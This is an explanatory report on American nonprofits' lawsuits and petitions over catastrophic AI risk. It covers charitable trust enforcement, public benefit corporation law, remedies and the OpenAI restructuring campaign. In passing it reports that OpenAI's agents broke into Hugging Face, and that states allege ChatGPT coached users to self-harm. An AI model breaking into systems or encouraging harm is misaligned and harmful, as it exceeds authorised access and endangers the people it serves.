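# Nonprofit Lawsuits over Catastrophic AI Risk: Legal Theories, Cases and Obstacles

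## Who sues over catastrophic AI risk, and what can a court do?

Since 2024, a few American nonprofits have gone to court, or appealed to state officials who can sue, hoping to slow or redirect the companies that build the most capable AI systems. They fear catastrophic risk, meaning mass harm such as an engineered pandemic or a cyberattack that nobody can stop. The most extreme form is existential risk, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

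Much of the early effort concerned OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which began as a charity and then moved toward becoming an ordinary company. More recently, nonprofits have challenged the research itself. On 12 November 2026, four of them asked a California court to freeze the development of frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They call the work a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole public. Legislators did not write charity or nuisance law with AI in mind, and whether either covers these claims is mostly an open question.

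### The organisations

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) is the group most closely focused on litigation over catastrophic AI risk. Tyler Whitmer, a commercial litigator with more than 15 years' experience, founded it in 2024, and it is still small. *Impact Litigation for Safe AI* (2026), the Berkman Klein Center's notice for a talk by Whitmer at Harvard, calls it the first nonprofit devoted to impact litigation for the safe development of AI, meaning cases chosen for their effect on people beyond the parties. LASST's job advertisement, *Lawyer* (2026), lists "AI-induced catastrophes" and man-made pandemics among the things the group exists to prevent. LASST has also organised virologists and epidemiologists to file briefs in litigation over the origins of COVID-19.

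Much of LASST's work happens outside court. LASST says its staff follow rulings on AI, file public records requests and read corporate filings. In one set of filings they found that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had stopped being a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit. LASST also runs a fund that pays the legal expenses of whistleblowers on unsafe AI. AIWI's *LASST*, a guide for these whistleblowers, describes the fund in detail.

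The Alliance for Secure AI, the trading name of Future Tech Insights Inc., was also founded to work on advanced AI. It launched in June 2025 to educate the public, policymakers and journalists, according to International Business Times' *Shifting the Narrative*, and began with a six-figure advertising campaign. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, had worked on Republican political campaigns. Before the group became a plaintiff in November 2026, its work was advertising and lobbying.

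Encode is harder to classify. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, at age 15, and it had three staff in 2025, according to Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025). Its work has ranged from legislation against AI-enabled sexual exploitation to safeguards on AI in nuclear weapons systems. It also co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required the largest developers to take steps against catastrophic harm. Encode mostly works on legislation, and Revanur told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi in 2026 that political advocacy is among the most neglected ways to make AI go well.

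The other three groups started out working on other issues. Ralph Nader founded Public Citizen in 1971 as a consumer watchdog. It had revenue of about $19.9 million in 2024, and its long-established litigation arm has brought more open-government cases than any other organisation. Heat Initiative campaigns for children's safety online. Irreplaceable Education Fund speaks for parents, teachers and workers who feel that AI is being imposed on them. These three joined the Alliance as plaintiffs in November, and LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) described the coalition as "online safety and consumer advocacy groups". That description seems fair, since only one of the four plaintiffs began with advanced AI as its main concern.

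Tech Justice Law, which is not part of the November suit, represents people already harmed by technology products. In autumn 2024 it sued Character.AI in what its *Ensuring AI Safety* describes as the first wrongful-death case against an AI chatbot company. Its lawyers test doctrines, including product liability, that anyone suing over a larger disaster would also want to use.

The smaller groups' funding has also come into dispute. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, formal demands for documents, to Encode and several other critics of its restructuring. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* quotes OpenAI's attorney Ann O'Leary, who said the groups kept dodging the question of "who is really funding them". Encode refused to hand over documents, saying that Musk does not fund it, and the targeted groups deny ties to Musk or Meta. One of OpenAI's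 clues, a thin one, was that the chair of another group lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The owners told reporters that the street used to be called Tesla Street.

### Five ways into a case

A nonprofit has the most control over a lawsuit, and the most exposure, when it is the plaintiff. It chooses the defendants, the legal claims and the remedy it seeks, and it can appeal if it loses. It must also have standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim, which usually means showing that the defendant's conduct has caused it a concrete injury. An organisation concerned about catastrophic AI risk may find that hard to show. A plaintiff must also open its own files to the other side.

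A nonprofit that acts as counsel avoids the standing problem, because standing depends on the client's injury. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which opened the November case, lists Whitmer of LASST as a lawyer alongside two private firms, Platkin LLP and Gerstein Harrow, but LASST itself is not a plaintiff. Tech Justice Law represents bereaved families in the same way. The drawback is that the lawyers owe their loyalty to the client, who may prefer a settlement to a precedent.

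An amicus brief is much cheaper than a lawsuit. It is a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case, and its author does not have to have been injured. Encode filed one, which LASST helped to write, in December 2024 in *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's suit against OpenAI, the company he had co-founded. Encode (2024) summarized its argument in a press release: OpenAI's nonprofit had a duty to put humanity's interests first, and under the proposed structure the company would have to balance public benefit against investors' interests. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell publicly supported the brief.

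But a court can refuse an amicus brief. The judge accepted Encode's brief and later refused one from former OpenAI employees, writing that the court did not find the documents helpful. A forum post on that refusal, *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*, offers a sensible guess that timing may explain the difference, since Encode wrote while the judge was still considering whether to block the restructuring. Amicus briefs can also defend a law that a company is challenging. In 2026, LASST and 28 other signatories urged a federal appeals court to uphold a California statute that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026).

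A nonprofit can petition a state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, who has more power to act than the nonprofit does. Attorneys general enforce the duties of charities, and they can investigate a company or negotiate with it without going to court. On 12 September 2025 Public Citizen wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, urging them to reject a plan to give OpenAI's nonprofit a $100 billion stake in the for-profit company. LASST had helped organise a coalition, Not For Private Gain, that lobbied the same two officials over the restructuring. However, an attorney general does not have to answer a petition, and the petitioner cannot appeal a refusal.

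The remaining route combines a petition with a lawsuit. A private person, called a relator, asks the attorney general for permission to sue in the state's name. California's statute on nonprofit corporations lists relators among those who may sue over a breach of charitable trust, which is the duty to use assets given for a charitable purpose only for that purpose. A relator relies on the state's standing and normally pays for the case, but the attorney general keeps control and can end it. The November plaintiffs are suing in their own names, not as relators, so they will have to establish their own standing.

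### What a court can order

Damages, the remedy most people think of first, are money paid for harm already done. They suit a family that has lost a child but fit poorly with a catastrophe, because the plaintiff has to wait for the harm, and the worst kind would leave nobody to collect. Even a lesser disaster might cost more than anyone could pay. To make this point, Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs cite Anthropic's stock-market filing of November 2026, in which they say the company warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident.

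A declaration is a court ruling on what the law requires, for instance that a charity's assets remain bound to its original purpose. It doesn't itself order anyone to act, but it is useful because if a company ignored it, the next lawsuit against that company would be easier to win.

These groups mostly want an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. A defendant who disobeys is in contempt of court and faces fines or, for individuals, jail. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days to preserve the status quo until both sides can argue fully. A preliminary injunction then applies until the case is decided, and a permanent one comes with the final judgment. The November plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which lets courts enjoin unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A private plaintiff suing under the UCL can win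 an injunction, or the return of money or property the defendant wrongly took, but not damages. State prosecutors can also seek civil penalties.

A court can attach conditions to an injunction instead of banning AI development outright. Florida, in a separate case, has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states want an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure that they are aligned with human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. A conditional order sounds milder than a freeze and is probably easier for a judge to grant, but it may be harder to enforce. An injunction has to be clear enough for the defendant to know what would violate it. A court would also have much more trouble checking whether a model shares human values than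 whether an outside inspector has been let in.

### From complaint to appeal

A civil case starts with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out the facts it alleges, its legal claims and the order it wants from the court. None of those facts has been proven at this point. Defendants sued in state court may try to move the case to federal court, where the rules on standing are often stricter.

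Defendants usually respond next with a motion to dismiss, which California's state courts call a demurrer. The judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether the law would then provide any remedy. The parties argue over whether a nonprofit may sue about the danger of AI and whether a doctrine such as public nuisance covers it, but nobody has to prove at this stage that the danger exists. Novel suits often end here, although judges commonly let a plaintiff amend a faulty complaint.

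If the case survives, the parties enter discovery, in which each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath. For a safety group, this may be nearly as valuable as winning, because it has no other way to get a developer's internal risk assessments and emails. Either side can then ask for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, by arguing that the facts that matter are not really in dispute.

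A jury often decides claims for damages, while a judge alone decides UCL claims and whether to grant an injunction. The loser can appeal, but appeal judges look for legal error and seldom disturb findings of fact, so a trial judge's finding about how dangerous a model is would be hard to overturn.

Litigation commonly takes years, while frontier AI advances within months, so a final judgment might concern models that nobody had designed when the complaint was filed. Preliminary injunctions are therefore important, because a plaintiff can request one near the start of a case and either side can appeal the ruling immediately. In California, an order that only forbids conduct generally stays in force during an appeal unless a court suspends it. A freeze on training could therefore take effect long before the courts settled whether it was justified.

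### Why they went to court

In their public statements, the groups complain mainly that the companies regulate themselves, and less that legislatures are slow. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, dozens of technology companies announced a voluntary safety alliance. J.B. Branch, who directs Public Citizen's work on federal AI policy, replied in *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can't Work* that the incident should end the illusion that such initiatives can substitute for government.

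The Trump administration has declined to pursue large-scale AI regulation for fear of losing ground to China, Hindustan Times reported, and states and private groups have turned to lawsuits instead. Encode was disappointed when California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Three months later it filed its amicus brief, and Revanur said "the courts must intervene". She did not mention the veto, so the timing only suggests that the veto prompted the filing. Encode also continued to pursue legislation and worked on SB 53, an AI safety law that California enacted in 2025.

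The plaintiffs also argue that no new law is needed. In *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), a joint statement that Public Citizen published and the Orlando Advocate reprinted, Public Citizen co-president Robert Weissman says the suit asks the court to "apply existing law". Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey who filed the complaint, goes further and calls it "patently illegal" to release products known to be unsafe. Tech Justice Law starts from a similar premise, that conduct which would be illegal for a person should not become immune because software carries it out. The argument is tactically useful because a judge unwilling to write AI policy might still enforce an existing statute. But it is also the argument defendants have the most room to contest, since existing law has never stopped an industry from developing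 a technology on the grounds that it might end the world.

Before the nonprofits sued, Tam Hunt, an individual plaintiff in Hawaii, asked a court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state, according to the legal news service MLex. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, Hunt pointed to the 2023 open letter in which technology leaders, including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Some plaintiffs want the opposite of a freeze. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) mentions a separate suit that accuses four developers of illegally agreeing to slow down.

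### The main cases

- **August 2024:** Musk sues OpenAI in federal court in California, alleging that it betrayed its charitable purpose (*Musk v. Altman*, also known as *Musk v. OpenAI*).
- **October 2024:** Megan Garcia, with Tech Justice Law among her lawyers, sues Character.AI, its co-founders and Google over her son's death.
- **1 June 2026:** Florida sues OpenAI and Altman over claims that ChatGPT is safe, as EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports; its September request for limits on new models was still pending in mid-November.
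- **October 2026:** Eight states sue OpenAI in courts across the country, alleging that ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others.
- **12 November 2026:** Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco.

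## Who may enforce a company's charitable or public purpose?

Most of the disputes over OpenAI rest on charitable trust law, which requires a charity to use its assets for their original purpose even if its directors later think of a better one. This duty binds nonprofit corporations as well as actual trusts. Very few people can sue to enforce it, and groups worried about AI usually can't. It is even harder for outsiders to enforce a promise of public benefit made by a company that isn't a charity, such as Anthropic.

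### A purpose that binds the money

California's leading case is *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964). In 1961 most of the trustees of an osteopathic college in Los Angeles began turning it into an ordinary medical school, and three of the 26 trustees sued to stop them. The attorney general had already reviewed the plan and declined to act because he thought it would not harm the public. Justice Traynor called that test "clearly incorrect" and wrote that a charity must use its assets for the purpose for which it received them, not merely in the public interest. The case reached the California Supreme Court before any trial, so the court decided only that the allegations, if true, described a breach, not whether the college was actually abandoning osteopathy.

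A board cannot drop a charitable purpose by vote. If the purpose has become impossible or impractical to carry out, the board can ask a court to change it under a doctrine called cy pres, but courts grant such requests sparingly.

*Holt* is useful to OpenAI's critics because it rules out the defence that a restructured company would do more good overall. But a judge can more easily check whether a college still trains osteopaths than whether OpenAI is fulfilling its purpose. OpenAI's articles of incorporation commit it "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Frazier (2025) observed in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* that a mission this broad could presumably cover any number of activities and structures.

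The coalition's open letter, Not for Private Gain (2025), answered that building AGI was never the mission, and that OpenAI's leaders had themselves described the nonprofit's control as the safeguard that kept profit from overriding the mission. OpenAI (2025), replying to a separate petition, denied any breach and called the trust itself "purported". The letter is persuasive about what the purpose was, but it is harder to establish whether that purpose required one particular corporate structure, and *Holt* does not resolve that question.

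### Why the attorney general sues

The named beneficiaries of a private trust have good reason to watch for misuse of their money, and they can sue the trustee over it. A charity serves an indefinite public, and no member of that public loses enough to justify paying for a lawsuit or can claim to speak for the rest. English common law therefore left enforcement to the attorney general, and American states kept that arrangement. California Government Code section 12598, for example, gives the state's attorney general the "primary responsibility" for supervising charitable trusts and protecting charities' assets.

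California Corporations Code section 5142 adds a short list of others who may sue over a breach of charitable trust:

- the corporation, or a member suing in its name;
- an officer or a director;
- a person with a contractual or property interest in the assets, or a reversionary one, meaning a right to get them back if the charity stops using them as agreed;
- a relator, whom the attorney general has permitted to sue.

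Outside nonprofits are not on this list, even if they have expertise in AI. This is why so much of the early activity over OpenAI consisted of letters. In the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action* (2025), a group of California foundations and nonprofits told Attorney General Rob Bonta that OpenAI's plans endangered charitable assets and asked him to act.

Funders can gain the right to enforce a charitable purpose only by writing enforceable conditions into their gifts. Musk sued as a donor and argued that his contributions carried such conditions, but Fortune (2026) reported that a jury ruled against him in May 2026.

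Section 5142 limits what a court can undo, even when the plaintiff is allowed to sue. A judge may cancel or block a contract only if everyone who signed it is a party to the case, the result is fair, and no signatory paid in good faith without knowing of the restriction. OpenAI's early investors might struggle to use this good-faith protection because, as Not for Private Gain pointed out, they signed agreements putting OpenAI's charter ahead of their returns.

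### Self-dealing and the sale of assets

Section 5233 of the same code is narrower, covering transactions between a charity and a director who has a material financial interest in them. The corporation, its members suing in its name, directors, officers and relators can challenge such a transaction, but they must bring the attorney general into the case. The section would be well suited to challenging a restructuring that gave a charity's directors valuable shares.

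A charity can also easily block or limit such a suit. Under *Notices and Requests to the Attorney General* in the California Code of Regulations, no court can grant a remedy once the attorney general or a court has approved the transaction, before or after it happened. If the charity instead files a written notice that sets out the material facts, a challenger has two years to sue. A board that expects criticism therefore has good reason to tell the attorney general early.

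Section 5913 requires a charity to notify the attorney general, normally 20 days in advance, before it disposes of all or substantially all of its assets outside the ordinary course of its activities. The regulations define "substantially all" as 75% of total value, by either book or market value, and treat linked transactions as one, so a board can't avoid the requirement by selling assets in stages. The section requires only notice. California requires the attorney general's consent before a nonprofit hospital changes hands, but it has no equivalent rule for a nonprofit AI laboratory. The notices, except for confidential material, go into a public file, so outside groups can read them and object.

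These sections apply most clearly to nonprofits formed in California. OpenAI's nonprofit is based there but incorporated in Delaware, and under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state of incorporation usually governs a company's internal duties. The petition that OpenAI answered in May 2025 argued that the doctrine did not apply, but OpenAI did not accept that argument either.

### Asking to sue in the state's name

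A person outside the list can apply to become a relator. The California Attorney General (2022) described the procedure in an amicus brief. The applicant submits a proposed complaint, a sworn statement of facts and a legal argument for suing in the people's name. The proposed defendant may respond, and the applicant may reply. A successful relator needs approval to amend the complaint and must report every motion and filing. The attorney general can take over the case at any stage.

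Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, applied unsuccessfully. In the refusal of 14 April 2025, quoted in MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025), supervising deputy Caitlin Noble wrote that Musk appeared to want the charitable assets for himself and that "a relator has no personal stake in the relief sought." Two months earlier, a consortium led by Musk had bid $97 billion for control of OpenAI, according to The Star's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025).

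OpenAI submitted the refusal to the federal judge the next day, in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). Musk asked the state to reconsider. Noble replied in June that there was "no statutory basis for reconsideration", according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025).

The reported reasons for the refusal concern Musk's motives and the public interest, not whether OpenAI had breached its trust, so they are weak evidence of how the attorney general's office would treat a different applicant. A safety nonprofit that wanted nothing for itself would fit the relator's role much better than a competitor does, even though standing usually requires a personal stake. But an attorney general who is already negotiating with a company has little reason to let an outsider sue it as well.

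### Directors who sue their own board

*Holt* also settled that minority trustees may sue the majority, over the attorney general's objection. Traynor accepted that charities need protection from harassing litigation but thought this concern "quite inapplicable" to trustees, who are few and have a duty to run the charity. They are also the most likely to notice something wrong. Justice McComb dissented, arguing that the statute named only the attorney general. The legislature later ended that argument by adding directors to the list of those who may sue.

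California law left open whether a director who sues can continue the case after the board removes her. Debra Turner sat on the board of the Conrad Prebys Foundation, a San Diego charity, and in May 2017 sued her four fellow directors over a $15 million settlement with the founder's disinherited son. That November the four re-elected one another but not Turner. The trial judge dismissed the case because Turner was no longer a director. The California Court of Appeal (2021) agreed, reasoning that only a continuing, "special and definite" relationship with the charity ensures that a plaintiff is suing for its benefit.

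In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), the California Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Chief Justice Guerrero's opinion relied partly on the wording of the nonprofit statute, which lets a director "bring an action". That most naturally means to start one, while the equivalent rule for shareholders of ordinary companies covers suits "instituted or maintained". Guerrero also reasoned that, under the other reading, directors accused of wrongdoing could end the case by voting out their accuser. The attorney general had sided with Turner for the same reason.

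Under *Turner*, a director of an AI charity who sues and then loses their board seat can continue the case, but one who resigns in protest and later decides to sue cannot rely on the ruling.

### Delaware's narrow exception

Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit and most large American companies are incorporated, also relies chiefly on its attorney general to enforce a charity's purpose. Not for Private Gain quotes Delaware authority under which an act posing "a palpable and identifiable threat" to a charity's goals is *ultra vires*, meaning outside the corporation's legal powers. That rule would give the attorney general a strong argument against a restructuring that posed such a threat, but it does not let anyone else make the argument in court.

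Outsiders can sometimes sue under the "special interest" exception. Traynor found in 1964 that most states that had considered the question let a person with a sufficient special interest enforce a charitable trust, and cited an older Delaware case among those in support. Courts apply the exception narrowly. The plaintiff's interest must differ from the general public's, usually because the plaintiff belongs to a small, identifiable group that the charity serves. For example, residents of an old people's home might qualify if its trustees planned to close it. A group that fears human extinction almost certainly would not, because everyone shares its interest in avoiding extinction.

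### Are there too few enforcers?

The main argument for limiting who may sue is that a charity pays its lawyers out of funds meant for its purpose, even if it wins. If anybody could sue, a rival or a disappointed grant applicant could do so repeatedly, and two courts might give the same board conflicting orders. Musk's application shows that the concern about rivals is realistic, since he ran a competing AI company and had just tried to buy the assets he proposed to protect.

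Critics reply that attorneys general cannot enforce these purposes alone, and California's attorney general agrees. In a 2022 brief, he counted more than 100,000 registered charities with over $854 billion in assets and conceded that his office could not reasonably investigate all alleged wrongdoing. Frazier thinks state attorneys general lack the resources and the political will to hold companies to account. He proposes a federal charter for frontier laboratories, under which a single authority such as Congress would review their corporate structure.

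The staffing argument is strong for a small foundation that gets little scrutiny. It is weaker for OpenAI, because two attorneys general were already examining its restructuring and the press was covering it closely. The critics have a point about political will, since both officials are elected and neither has to justify to a judge a decision not to sue. But a federal charter would not obviously help, because it would give the same choice to different politicians.

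### Public benefit corporations

All of this concerns charities, but the companies that now build frontier models are for-profit, and two of the largest are public benefit corporations (PBCs). OpenAI's operating company became one in October 2025, on terms agreed with the two states, and Anthropic has long been one. The attorneys general still supervise OpenAI's nonprofit, which holds a stake in the company. But in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*, Dorff and Whitmer (2025) warned before the deal that the attorneys general might end up giving orders to a nonprofit without the power to carry them out. Anthropic did not grow out of a charity, so they have no such nonprofit to supervise there.

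Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Under section 365(b), however, directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. They satisfy the balancing duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Dorff and Whitmer conclude that a PBC's board may choose profit over purpose. Anthropic acknowledges in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the PBC form does not make directors directly accountable to other stakeholders.

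Only stockholders can enforce the balance, and under section 367 the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. The older version, in Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), covered only derivative suits, which a stockholder brings on the company's behalf, but the current one covers every kind of action.

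Another kind of derivative suit has no minimum shareholding requirement. In *Caremark* (1996), the Delaware Court of Chancery recognised that directors can be liable for failing to oversee the company. Later decisions require plaintiffs to show bad faith, meaning that the board either made no effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks or had one and consciously ignored its warnings. Plaintiffs rarely win, but in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a claim proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety.

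### Could a safety nonprofit sue Anthropic as a shareholder?

Suppose a nonprofit buys shares in Anthropic, which listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, and later sues because it believes the board approved a model that was too dangerous to release. The company's certificate of incorporation commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" (quoted in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

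The shareholding threshold is manageable. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) put Anthropic's expected valuation at $1.5 trillion, 2% of which is $30 billion, so the lower $2 million alternative for listed companies applies. At the offer price of $83, given in the investor guide *Anthropic IPO* (2026), a plaintiff would need about 24,100 shares, or fewer if the price rises, because the statute uses the value on the day the suit begins. Two million dollars is around a tenth of Public Citizen's annual revenue, so a small group would have to pool its shares with those of sympathetic investors, which section 367 permits. The nonprofit would still own its shares, though they could lose value.

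The other rules for derivative suits are harder for a nonprofit to meet. A plaintiff must have owned shares when the board made the challenged decision, so a nonprofit that bought shares at the listing could not challenge earlier releases. The plaintiff must also keep its shares until the case ends, because the protection *Turner* gives a charity's ousted director does not extend to shareholders who sell. Before suing, it must ask the board to bring the claim itself or show that at least half the directors could not consider that request impartially. That would be hard to show if most of them had nothing personal to gain from the release.

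The merits look worse, because the stated purpose is to *develop* advanced AI, and a demand that Anthropic stop building it would contradict the text the nonprofit relied on. A claim that the board had not acted "responsibly" is more promising, but directors who had read the safety evaluations and debated the release could argue that their decision was informed and that many sensible people would have made it. Under Section 365(c), failing to balance does not by itself count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the certificate provides otherwise. If Anthropic's certificate contains the usual clause shielding directors from damages, the nonprofit could seek little more than an injunction or a declaration.

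The same leniency protects a board that gives up profit for safety. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, Anthropic warns investors in its filing that some decisions may conflict with their financial interests. A hedge fund with $2 million of shares could sue over such a decision as easily as a nonprofit could sue over one that put profit ahead of safety, and would probably lose for the same reason.

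A *Caremark* claim would avoid the $2 million threshold, unless the judge decided it was really a balancing claim. But The Standard reports that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, which makes it hard to argue that no system of oversight exists. The nonprofit would need evidence that directors knew of serious warnings and ignored them. Its chances would improve if those warnings concerned breaches of a law, such as California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, because Delaware judges are much less willing to hold directors liable for taking a business risk that turned out badly. The nonprofit would also normally have to wait until the company had suffered some loss, which limits the claim's usefulness in preventing a catastrophe.

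Anthropic tries to make up for the weakness of PBC law with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and can elect a majority of the board. The trust's independence is limited. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the seventh director, who could break a tie, also needs the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A nonprofit with ordinary shares has no say in what the trustees do, and the founders, with 50.1% of the vote, could defeat any shareholder proposal they disliked.

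Under Delaware law, a stockholder, unlike an outside group, may inspect certain corporate records, including board minutes, for a proper purpose such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. The legislature narrowed this right in 2025, and the company can contest a request. Even so, a nonprofit stockholder that wanted to know how Anthropic's directors weighed a dangerous release would probably learn more by requesting the minutes than by suing over the company's mission.

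## What did the campaign over OpenAI's restructuring achieve?

Nonprofits campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring from January 2024 to October 2025, almost entirely by writing to attorneys general, because outsiders can seldom sue over a breach of charitable trust. OpenAI gave up its plan to end the nonprofit's control of the company, and California and Delaware attached conditions to the restructuring that went ahead. The critics achieved much less on investors' profits and on who would govern AGI. The two states and Elon Musk also deserve some of the credit for what the critics won.

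### A company under a charity

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab and raised about $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of it from Musk, according to OpenAI (2024). By 2019 its leaders thought building AGI would cost about $10 billion. They set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money, and the nonprofit ran it through a wholly owned management company. Not For Private Gain (2025) quoted the subsidiary's operating agreement, under which the duty to the mission took precedence over "any obligation to generate a profit".

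OpenAI capped investors' returns. The cap for the first round was 100 times the original investment, as Public Citizen noted in a September 2024 letter, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. Anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. The cap was high, but OpenAI's leaders expected AGI to create far more wealth than any existing company had, and in that case most of it would have gone to the nonprofit.

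OpenAI also reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and its contract with Microsoft, a major investor, gave Microsoft no rights to AGI technology. In its Charter, a public statement of its principles, OpenAI made a "stop-and-assist" promise that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping.

It is much less clear that the nonprofit's control worked in practice. In November 2023 its board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but nearly all the staff sided with him, and he soon returned. Public Citizen concluded that the company was controlling the charity. On 9 January 2024, well before OpenAI announced any restructuring, Public Citizen (2024) asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate whether to seek the nonprofit's dissolution.

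### The December 2024 plan

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a PBC with ordinary shares, which would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares in the PBC at a value set by independent advisers, and would hire its own staff to pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

OpenAI wanted to restructure to raise money. It said that investors supplying capital on this scale needed conventional equity, and that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission. Critics saw that restriction as the structure's purpose.

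OpenAI also had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to secure the full $40 billion of a funding round led by SoftBank, Fortune reported. This gave the attorneys general a good deal of leverage, because even a lawsuit that OpenAI eventually won could have made it miss the deadline.

### What the critics asked for

The Not For Private Gain letter of 17 April 2025 went to Bonta and Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general. Its signatories included ten former OpenAI employees and three Nobel laureates. They argued that, because the charity exists to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, the attorneys general should ask whether giving up control would advance that purpose, not whether the price was fair.

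The signatories thought no amount of money could compensate the nonprofit for giving up control of OpenAI. A nonprofit that controls a leading AI company can influence how the company builds AGI and whether it releases it. If it sold that control, it could not buy the same influence elsewhere. OpenAI was also not proposing to spend the proceeds on making AGI safe. *Not for Private Gain* compared the plan to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes.

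One objection is that control of a company is worth little if the company cannot raise enough money to stay at the frontier. The signatories answered that OpenAI had accepted competitive disadvantages when it chose the structure, and that its duty to humanity was the main thing that distinguished it from its rivals. They added that if the aim was for an American company to reach AGI before a Chinese one, OpenAI could lend its computers and staff to another American developer. This suggestion is consistent with the Charter, but it is hard to imagine a board acting on it. The argument also depends on the nonprofit being able to use its control, which the events of November 2023 had put in doubt.

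Public Citizen wanted the attorneys general to dissolve the nonprofit and give its assets, including the controlling interest in the company, to independent charities. It repeated the request in September 2025, after OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control and also receive a stake worth $100 billion. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* warned that under this plan the company would answer to its own nonprofit and almost nobody else. It urged the officials, if they allowed the plan, to at least direct the stake to independent charities.

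Public Citizen also questioned whether the nonprofit would be paid enough. OpenAI's valuation had risen from $86 billion to about $500 billion in under two years, and Public Citizen attributed much of the rise to the expected change in structure. It argued that the nonprofit should receive at least the value created by removing the profit caps, quite possibly more than $100 billion. The "no sale price" argument counts against Public Citizen's fallback, which would have given the new charities money without any say over the technology, but not against its main demand, which would have given them the controlling interest.

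A third group took a position closer to Public Citizen's. In April 2025, a coalition of more than 50 California labour and nonprofit organisations, including philanthropic foundations, petitioned Bonta, according to KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*. The coalition wanted him to block the restructuring, have the charity's assets properly valued, and transfer them to charities "fully independent of OpenAI". It cited nonprofit health providers that became for-profit companies in the 1990s. These groups were mainly concerned with where the charity's wealth should go, while the open letter focused more on who would decide whether a dangerous model was released.

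### OpenAI changes course

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, said that the decision followed talks with "civic leaders" and both attorneys general's offices. OpenAI would still remove the caps on profit. Altman said that they had made sense when one company might dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. Competition would make the enormous profits that the caps were meant to catch less likely, but if investors did not expect such profits, it is odd that they cared so much about removing the caps.

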